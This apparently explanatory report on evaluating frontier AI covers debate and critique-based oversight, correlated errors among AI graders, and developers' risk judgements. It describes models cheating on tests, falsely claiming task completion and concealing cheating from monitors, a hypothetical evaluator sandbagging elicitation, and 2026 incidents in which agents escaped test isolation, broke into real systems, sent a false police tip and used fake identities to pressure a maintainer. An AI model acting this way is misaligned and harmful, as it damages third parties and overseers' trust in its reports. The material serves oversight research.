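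Marro and colleagues replaced the human adjudicators with weak models to simulate people judging superhuman models. The ranking of models barely changed, even with GPT-3.5 as the adjudicator. To test how reliable the eight models were as critics, they compared the models' critiques with a stronger model's verdicts, which stood in for the truth. The critiques matched those verdicts 88% to 96% of the time, depending on the model, while the models' share of correct answers ranged from 16% to 99%. Marro and colleagues conclude that catching errors is substantially easier than avoiding them.

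An answer that survives criticism may still be wrong, because the critics may all have missed the error. As a partial check, Marro and colleagues looked for surviving answers to the same question that contradicted each other. They found contradictions in 14% to 18% of pairs involving GPT-3.5 but in at most 0.4% of pairs of frontier models. They take this as a sign that fewer errors escape detection as models improve. But contradictions would also become rarer if frontier models increasingly made the same mistakes.

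The method works only if wrong answers contain errors that someone can verify from a short excerpt. Such errors are common in mathematics and programming but not in policy analysis. The method could give false assurance if models learn to make errors that escape this kind of check. Marro and colleagues say that evaluators will need a fundamentally different approach if people can no longer settle even the narrow disputes. Another problem for dangerous-capability evaluations is that the method counts an answer as a failure if it is too obscure to check, even though an attack that nobody understands can still work.

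### When a weaker judge can check a stronger model

Critique-resilient benchmarking is related to debate, a method that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two equally capable models argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge, human or AI, decides which answer is right. Its proponents hope that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend.

In theory, if the number of debate rounds can grow with the size of the problem, a judge with limited computing power can verify the answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) objects that this theoretical work mostly ignores how to make a model learn to give correct answers. The guarantee also assumes that the debaters play as well as possible, so it doesn't cover a debater that misses a flaw or withholds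 it.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight depends on the gap in ability. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to get past an overseer, and rated both sides with Elo scores, the system used in chess. If the overseer's rating in a game is G and its opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

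An overseer rated 200 points below its opponent wins 24% of the time, one rated 400 points below wins 9%, and one rated 800 points below wins 1%. These ratings are specific to each game, and a gap in general ability can produce a larger or smaller gap in a game's ratings. Engels and colleagues therefore fitted curves relating skill at each game to general ability, which they took from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking. The table gives their estimates for a 400-point gap in general ability, assuming the best use of intermediate overseers.

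| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the secret killer in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right side after hearing both | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate looks far better than the other games, but a judge guessing at random would be right 50% of the time. More encouragingly, judges did better on the main set of questions as they became more capable, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In the programming game, attackers gained more from general ability than overseers did because stronger models wrote working backdoors more often, though these were no harder to spot.

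These figures are estimates from fairly simple games in which models were instructed to act as adversaries, and the success rates fall further as the gap in ability grows. The figures can't be applied to real evaluations, but they show that the same gap can matter much more in one task than in another.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model propose a solution to a programming or logic problem and another agree or disagree with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. Compared with hearing only the proposer's side, debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings and made no difference in the other two. In one pairing where debate helped, the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles by itself, while the debating model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, could solve 62.5%.

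Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge checked much less after receiving a critique, summarising the criticism rather than testing it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but evaluators could easily test both conditions before relying on a judge. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, so they may not need a full debate.

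Debate modestly improved human judgment in experiments reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). The 507 participants judged pairs of opposing statements about unfamiliar technologies. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, whereas talking to a single model that argued for one answer didn't help. Accuracy started low partly by design, because about half the participants began with a false belief about the topic. Even after the debate, it was not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

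Debate had mixed effects on AI judges in the same study. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also describe a 2026 experiment in which training models by debate made them better at mathematics but also taught them to exploit the judge's weaknesses. So a judge that works well on today's debaters may do worse on models trained to persuade it.

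### Graders that make the same mistakes

Evaluators often add more graders to make up for the weaknesses of one. This works only if the graders make different mistakes.

Suppose two graders each miss 10% of the errors in a set of answers. If their misses are independent, only 1% of errors get past both (0.1 × 0.1). But suppose they share a blind spot that covers 8% of all errors. Out of 1,000 errors, both miss the same 80. Each misses another 20 of the remaining 920, but these rarely overlap, so about 8% of errors still get past both. Adding a third grader with the same blind spot would hardly help. Pairing one of the graders with a worse one that misses 30% of errors independently would work better, because only 3% would get past both.

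In the example, the shared blind spot makes joint misses eight times as common, which is close to what researchers have measured. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

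Model graders also tend to favour models that resemble them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models mark the answers of other models without an answer key. To measure how similar two models' mistakes are, they started from a formula that removes the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

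In the simple form of the similarity measure, two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree 91% of the time, they exceed that level by 9 percentage points out of a possible 18, so their similarity is 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to use the probabilities that models assign to each answer and to count different wrong answers as disagreement.

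Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. This was partly deserved, because more accurate models also resembled the judges more. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5 7B as correct but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though Llama did better on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

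Anthropic tested a narrower kind of favouritism by showing Claude models transcripts of bad behaviour labelled as written by either Claude or another company's model. Mythos 5.1 was more lenient when the label said Claude, by about 0.1 points on a ten-point scale, making it the first model since Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias. The effect is tiny, but the test measures only the effect of the label. A grader unaffected by the label can still overlook an error it would have made itself.

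Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trend, and also finds that models from the same developer make more similar errors. But choosing graders from different companies may not help much at the frontier. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as strongly correlated between frontier models from different companies as between three of Google's Gemini models. Using a different type of grader may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of automated judge and still found correlated errors.

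To estimate how much independent evidence a panel provides, researchers use the formula

effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. In Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judged whether one sentence followed from another. The correlation was 0.39, so the panel was worth about 2.2 independent judges, and no number of similar judges could raise that above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would have been expected to produce less than one such case. When they were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time. The panel never did meaningfully better than its best member.

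Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But Hossain and colleagues found the same problem with other data, along with a partial remedy. Adding five weaker open-weight models to six frontier models doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. Accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, however, and a panel of just three frontier models reached 93.3%. Diversity reduces shared errors, but a simple majority vote can lose that benefit by letting weak judges outvote strong ones.

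### A trusted weak evaluator or a strong untrusted one

Evaluators may have to choose between a weaker model they have good reason to trust and a stronger one that might be working against them. The weaker model makes more mistakes, but not deliberately, and evaluators can estimate its error rate by testing it on problems with known answers. The results with GPT-3.5 as an adjudicator suggest that it can settle disputes about work far beyond its own ability, as long as another model finds the errors.

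Even weak models were reliable critics in that experiment, but it covered only mathematics, and problems can be harder to find in other settings. Before training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used older models to look for ways to cheat in its computer-use environments, but they missed some that Mythos 5.1 later found. Anthropic has since got weaker models to find more of these loopholes by giving them much more computing time and better prompts and tools. That narrows the gap, but as Mahran's theory describes, a weak evaluator still can't report a difference it can't perceive.

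A strong AI evaluator can find subtler errors and elicit more of the tested model's abilities, but it might hide what it finds. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) warns that a model which quietly undermined evaluations could leave every later safety argument resting on corrupted evidence. Such a model could do this without falsifying anything, by deliberately doing a poor job of eliciting another model's abilities and then truthfully reporting that the test didn't show a dangerous one.

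Suppose a trusted weak evaluator finds 40% of serious problems, while a strong one finds 90% if it is honest and reports none if it isn't. The strong evaluator finds more on average unless the chance that it is dishonest exceeds 56%. That average is misleading if the strong evaluator and the model under test come from similar training, because the evaluator is then most likely to be dishonest when the tested model is also misaligned, which is when the problems matter most. Using both evaluators is safer. They find 40% of problems when the strong one is dishonest and, if their misses are independent, 94% when it is honest.

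The better choice of evaluator also depends on what the evaluator reports. If a strong, untrusted model produces a working exploit, a program can confirm that it works, so nobody has to trust the model. If the model reports that it found nothing, the report is reliable only if the model is honest. Testers can plant known problems to see whether the model reports them, but a dishonest model that recognised the planted problems could report those and conceal the rest.

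For dangerous capabilities that are easy to check, it makes sense to use the strongest available model to search and a trusted model, a program or a person to verify what it finds. This approach fails when the verifier can't follow the evidence. If a strong evaluator concludes that a pathogen designed by another model wouldn't spread, a weaker one may be unable to tell whether that assessment is honest.

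## Cheating on tests and containing them

A program that checks a model's result may not check how the model got it, so a model that finds the answer key can score as well as one that solves the problem. In an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids.

When a model cheats on a test, passing no longer proves that it has the ability being tested. Cheating can also hurt people who have nothing to do with the test. In 2026, models trying to pass hacking exercises broke into real companies' computers.

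### Harder tasks and more cheating

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one suite of software tasks, but in every run of one harder task.

A year later, agents "routinely attempted to cheat" on METR's hardest tasks, according to its first Frontier Risk Report (May 2026), as quoted by the podcaster Robert Wiblin. For the report, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. On one programming task, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts once METR had made the task hard enough. In another case, Opus 4.6 was instructed to use an older model, GPT-3.5, but the account provided had no credit left. Opus 4.6 noted that only the output would be scored, searched online for a free model and used that instead.

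AI companies usually report much lower rates. Wiblin explains that cheating becomes this frequent only when tasks are extremely difficult or impossible. For example, OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task, and the model falsely claimed to have completed it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for its predecessor.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model in the institute's own cyber tests tried to cheat some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rate for GPT-5.4 as 14.1%. More capable models did not clearly cheat more often, and AISI concludes that cheating depends on how developers train a model as well as on its ability. Cheating could still become a bigger problem as models improve. Evaluators have to give stronger models harder tasks, which seem to provoke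 more cheating, and a stronger model may find ways to cheat that are more damaging and harder to spot.

### How to score a run in which the model cheated

A time-horizon evaluation involves about 1,000 runs. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag possible cheating, and its staff flag more runs by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide which scores to change. METR normally counts a cheated run as a failure.

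Counting cheated runs as failures is a convention, because a model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly. Suppose a model attempts a hard task ten times, cheats eight times, solves it honestly once and fails honestly once. Its success rate is 10% if cheating counts as failure and 90% if it counts as success. If evaluators discard the cheated runs, the rate is 50%, based on only two runs.

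GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that this choice determined the result. METR calculated its 50% time horizon in all three ways.

| Treatment of cheated runs | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR had no data for several of the most informative long tasks after discarding the cheated runs, which sounds like the fairest way to handle them. It considered none of the three figures robust. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. The independent test therefore added little to what OpenAI's own results already suggested.

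Evaluators can fix the flaw that a model exploited and run the task again, but they may not have time if the release is a week or two away. METR thinks the wording of the instructions also affects how often models cheat.

### Cheating that nobody notices

Rescoring works only on the cheating that evaluators find. When AISI asked models whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited, the models didn't reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. Sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating, then went ahead anyway.

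AISI therefore has an automated monitor read everything a model does, and its staff manually review transcripts for every capability evaluation it publishes. AISI estimated how much cheating the monitor misses by testing it on cases that people had already identified. This test can't measure how often the monitor misses cheating that people would miss too, which could be most of the cheating by a superhuman model.

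A fall in detected cheating could mean that models are cheating less or that they have learned to evade detection. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. If future models appear to misbehave much less, METR may become more worried. Telling the two explanations apart would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

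### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string. There were 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents running mainly on an unreleased research model got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and from each other. They shared discoveries on an improvised message board and searched other companies' systems for solutions. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Of the tasks they discussed on the message board, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones.

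Most of the agents had already got the right flag by cheating. Some had read online that the grader would also check whether they had used the intended flaw, so they kept looking for a genuine solution. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, and the attack on Hugging Face didn't improve the agents' scores.

OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning, but had not run them on these tests. It later found that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI also strengthened the isolation of its test environments and began teaching models to stop when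 a task is broken or impossible. It paused some training, and in late August its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold.

The Hugging Face incident prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its cyber test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models gained access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfigured environment at an outside testing partner left them connected. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which the first search had missed.

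The UK's AISI had its own incident in a test where it had deliberately allowed internet access. Its *Incident Report* found that agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent running on Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

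Anthropic disclosed more cases in October. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, which had been assigned to invent and perform tasks on random web pages, sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide, Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports. In other cases, Claude models ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw or worked around restrictions on data. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the earlier incidents. The company still turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

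Anthropic had already changed its cyber testing by then. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards must now commit to practices that include working offline by default and confirming beforehand that each challenge is solvable. They should also phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"), since a claim can turn out to be false.

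### What isolation costs

AISI had given its agents internet access because a human attacker would have it, and because the agents needed to download tools. Without internet access, a test draws out less of a model's ability and is easier for the model to recognise as a test. How much evaluators lose depends on the task. A model looking for a flaw in a program needs little beyond the program itself, but an attack on a company may begin with research into its staff, suppliers and public systems, which an offline test can only imitate.

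Testers face a similar choice about whether to leave safeguards in place. When OpenAI recreated the conditions of its incident, adding ChatGPT's normal software and instructions cut the model's tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. But testers deliberately remove such safeguards when they measure what a model can do.

Realism creates a further problem if containment fails. Evaluators want a simulation that a model can't distinguish from the real world, but a model that can't tell the difference may attack a real company, believing it to be part of the test. Anthropic at first explained its incidents largely this way, pointing out that cyber tests often contain realistic details, so a model can't conclude from a realistic target that it has left the simulation.

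After further study, Anthropic decided that this explanation had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs. Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry, and 15 real systems installed it. Researchers edited the transcript of that attack to make the environment look more obviously real, then reran the model from points within it. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous, so making simulations easier to recognise would not have been enough to prevent the attack. A clear statement of which systems were off limits might have helped more, and it would barely reduce realism, because professional security testers also work within an agreed scope.

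Evaluators can also keep a restricted connection and monitor it closely. AISI is building finer network controls and monitoring that can block actions as they happen. This preserves much of the realism, but when an action is blocked, evaluators learn only that the model attempted it, not whether it would have worked. Monitors can also miss incidents. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic's new monitors that block actions live reliably caught such behaviour.

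Superhuman hackers are hard to test safely because the sandbox is safe only if the model can't break out of it, which depends on the very ability the test is meant to measure. Anthropic asks its partners to have the model try to escape first, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. This is a reasonable precaution with today's models, but a failed escape may only mean that the model didn't try hard enough or that evaluators didn't elicit its full ability, and the second sandbox has to hold if the first one doesn't. Physically disconnecting the computers would depend less on the model's limits but would make the test less realistic.

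### Incidents as evidence of capability

When a model breaks out of a test, evaluators still get some useful evidence, since a successful attack on a real company is better evidence of ability than any simulated one. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws and used them against real systems, which would settle the matter for a developer unsure whether its models could do this. In a hacking test, cheating may even demonstrate more skill than the intended solution would have.

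The evidence is less clear about which system has the ability. OpenAI says the agents could do far more by pooling their work and computing power than any one of them could alone. The incident therefore shows what a large group could do with a great deal of computation, and a single agent may be much less capable.

Incidents can't establish an upper limit on capability either. In the three cases that Anthropic first disclosed, the models used only basic techniques. They may not have been capable of more, or the targets may have been so poorly defended that basic techniques were enough. The attack on the open-source project failed because a person was careful, so it is little evidence of how the same model would do against someone less careful.

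The frequency of incidents is also a poor guide to how models behave in general. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went out of scope in nine of its 43 runs in the AISI test (about 21%). Anthropic's first search found six such runs in 141,006 (about one in 23,500). These rates come from different models, tasks and network settings, so neither predicts what would happen in a new test.

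To get comparable figures, Anthropic built a simulated version of a hacking exercise that had no solution within the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about assuming they would behave the same way on the real internet.

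## How developers judge risk once tests are saturated

A test that models pass easily can't help a developer decide whether a new model has crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic reached this point with its tests of automated AI research in 2026, and its decisions that year show what it used instead.

### Why Anthropic dropped its AI-research tests

Anthropic worries about a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI development, and the better AI that results speeds it up further. It wants its threshold to trigger early in such a loop. A model reaches the threshold if it could do the work of all Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI roughly doubles the pace of AI progress, fitting two years of progress into one. A doubling that came from hiring or extra computing power wouldn't count.

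Anthropic used to test for these abilities with a set of automated research tasks. It converted many of the pass marks into the number of hours a skilled person would need to reach them. Mythos Preview got these results in April 2026.

| Task | Pass mark | Human time it represents | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make low-level AI code run faster | 300 times faster | 40 hours | 399 times |
| Forecast a time series | Error below 5.3 | 40 hours | 4.55 |
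| Speed up the training of a language model | More than 4 times faster | 4 to 8 hours | 52 times |
| Train a simulated four-legged robot | Score above 12 | 4 hours | 30.87 |
| Write a compiler | 90% of complex tests | 40 hours | 77.2% |

Mythos Preview missed only the compiler mark. Failing these tasks had been evidence that a model couldn't speed up research much, but passing was never strong evidence that it could, because the tasks have clear goals and automatic scores, and much of research has neither. Once models passed, the results were of little use as evidence either way, so Anthropic left them out of its decision on Mythos Preview and had stopped running the tasks by September.

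The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in February 2026, no longer requires the company to match each model to an AI Safety Level. Anthropic still has to address whether it has crossed its thresholds, but the policy puts more weight on an overall judgement of risk, which Anthropic publishes in regular Risk Reports covering all its models. This lets the company weigh evidence that can't be reduced to a pass mark, but it also makes the decision harder to check, because outsiders can no longer just compare a score with a threshold.

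Judging risk is harder once tests are saturated, as Anthropic's first Risk Report showed. In it, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that the evidence didn't establish the conclusion. Part of that evidence was a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". More broadly, METR objected that Anthropic's argument didn't account for the possibility that AI could accelerate research substantially before fully automating it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

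### Judging a model by working with it

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic's main evidence was its staff's experience of using the model extensively. The model didn't seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. The Responsible Scaling Officer made this judgement after talking to employees and observing their work. The company admitted that the basis for it was hard to show to others, because the model did so well on any task defined clearly enough to serve as a test.

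It did publish some examples of failures. In one, the model was trying to make a program faster and ran about 160 more experiments, most of them reruns of identical code to get a lucky measurement. It then recorded one outlier as a new best. A competent researcher wouldn't do this, so the example is decent evidence that the model can't fully replace one. It is much weaker evidence that the model can't speed up research, because a flawed assistant can still save a lot of time.

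Anthropic also surveyed 18 staff. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to after three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as they had for the previous model, but it didn't hold those discussions. With only 18 respondents, a few different answers would change the result.

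To judge whether AI was accelerating its research, Anthropic had to explain why its capability index was rising faster than before. It interviewed the people behind the gains and concluded that they had made the advances without significant help from AI. Outsiders can't check this because the details are commercially sensitive. A speed-up before Mythos Preview also can't be used to measure how much Mythos Preview itself would help, because a model's contribution to research shows up only in later models.

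Technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic argued that this gain fell far short of doubling overall progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas at scale. It estimated that a doubling would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger.

Suppose overall progress speeds up by a factor of u^k when staff become u times as productive. On that estimate, doubling progress takes a 40-fold gain, so 40^k = 2 and k is about 0.19. A fourfold gain would then speed up progress by only 4^0.19, or about 1.3 times. This result depends heavily on k. If k were 0.5, the same fourfold gain would double the pace.

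Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, but held this view "with less confidence than for any prior model". It reached the same decision about Claude Mythos 5 in June and Claude Opus 5 in July.

### CoBench and the September decision

By September, Anthropic had a new internal test, CoBench, made from real problems its engineers had solved. The model being tested gets a snapshot of the company's code, logs, documents and internal messages from before the solution, and has to find the root cause of the problem. Another model grades the answer against the cause the engineers found.

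Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85% on CoBench, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that. As with the older tests, a low score is evidence that a model can't replace the staff, but a high score wouldn't prove that it can. CoBench's problems are much closer to real work than those in the older tests, though people have found the cause of every one. The test also doesn't cover deciding which research is worth doing, and it can't rule out that a model well short of replacing anyone could still speed up research.

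Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse than Opus 5 on CoBench, although staff found it somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suggested that the lower score might be an artefact of the test, perhaps because Mythos 5.1 ran shorter investigations. That may well be right, but Anthropic leaned towards the staff's impression when the score disagreed with it, which makes CoBench a weak check on staff judgement.

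Anthropic again decided that the model had not crossed the threshold. It saw no sustained doubling of progress due to AI, though it warned that its indicators lag and would not readily show a very recent acceleration. It also interpreted the jump in its capability index at Mythos Preview as a one-time event that raised the trend line without making it steeper.

METR's brief outside check relied mainly on information from Anthropic and only partly supported this decision. In METR's own tests, Mythos 5.1 did much better than Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 on Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model quickly, although METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had trained its models for similar tasks. Mythos 5.1 performed below expert level on the two evaluations that required the most judgement, an open-ended research task called Sunlight and a set of conceptual arguments.

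METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but that it would noticeably speed up researchers. It tentatively suspected that these abilities weren't enough to accelerate research drastically. Anthropic correctly cited the findings as consistent with its assessment, but METR had noted that it did not intend its work to verify compliance with any specific threshold.

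### What METR found in November

While Anthropic was preparing that decision, METR was already studying the company in much more depth. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. The benchmark data included scores for unreleased models, but METR did not ask for or receive access to the models themselves.

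METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's capability index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do.

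According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR found a sustained speed-up likelier than a single jump once it took the scores of unreleased models into account. In September, Anthropic had drawn the opposite conclusion from the scores of its released models.

The threshold counts only acceleration caused by AI, so METR also had to estimate how much of the speed-up AI had caused. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the explanation. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate, just under Anthropic's threshold. If the pace tripled, AI alone would have raised it to 2.6 times the old rate, above the threshold.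 The available data aren't enough to determine whether Anthropic had crossed it.

Staff impressions are also inconclusive. In informal polls in October, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In the simple formula above, with k at 0.19, a 12-fold gain would speed up overall progress by a factor of about 1.6.

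In a separate review, METR criticised how Anthropic had described the same uncertainty in its August Risk Report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. Brinsa reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

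The public wording was literally accurate, but it presented a very uncertain estimate as a clear statement that Anthropic was below the line. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's report in general, arguing that Anthropic concedes versions of several objections without changing its conclusions.

On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Ten weeks earlier, it had decided that Mythos 5.1 was below the threshold. The two conclusions are consistent because the threshold covers expected as well as observed acceleration.

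Including expectations is sensible for an early warning, because proof of a feedback loop would come only once the loop was under way. But it also gives the company a lot of discretion. No test result required Anthropic to declare the threshold met in November or would have prevented it from waiting until the following spring.

### Acting before the evidence is clear

Developers can avoid some of these arguments by applying safeguards when they can't rule out a capability. OpenAI did this in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT Agent as having "High" biological capability without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026 it took the same approach to cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex. Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each of its main capability thresholds. When Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025, the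 company judged that the model was still below the main threshold but sped up its work on safeguards.

Anthropic has been similarly cautious in biology. It judged that Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon, but it still gave both models stronger biological safeguards than it gave its weaker models.

Anthropic handled another saturated test differently. On a test of running influence campaigns, a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range associated with Anthropic's higher risk tier for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because models had saturated the test and its targets were simulated people. Both criticisms are fair, but they would apply equally to a reassuring score. If developers act on worrying results from some flawed tests and set aside others, they need to explain why.

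Developers are more willing to take precautions that disrupt their business little. Classifiers that block questions about pathogens, for example, inconvenience relatively few customers. If the danger is that AI speeds up AI research, the obvious precaution is to use it less for research, which would slow the developer down relative to its competitors. Developers therefore have a stronger incentive to wait for clear evidence before acting on this danger, even though such evidence is hardest to get for AI research.

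Precautionary classifications also become less informative over time. Once a developer has put a series of models in the same category, the category doesn't show whether the latest model is slightly or vastly more dangerous than the first.

### Assessors inside the companies

If the important evidence is internal data and staff experience, outside evaluators need to be inside the company to see it. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to serve as embedded assessors. They work within an agreed scope and publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

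The comparison with bank examiners overstates these assessors' authority, because they lack examiners' legal powers and depend on the company's cooperation. Anthropic, for example, could turn down individual requests during METR's eleven-week study. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

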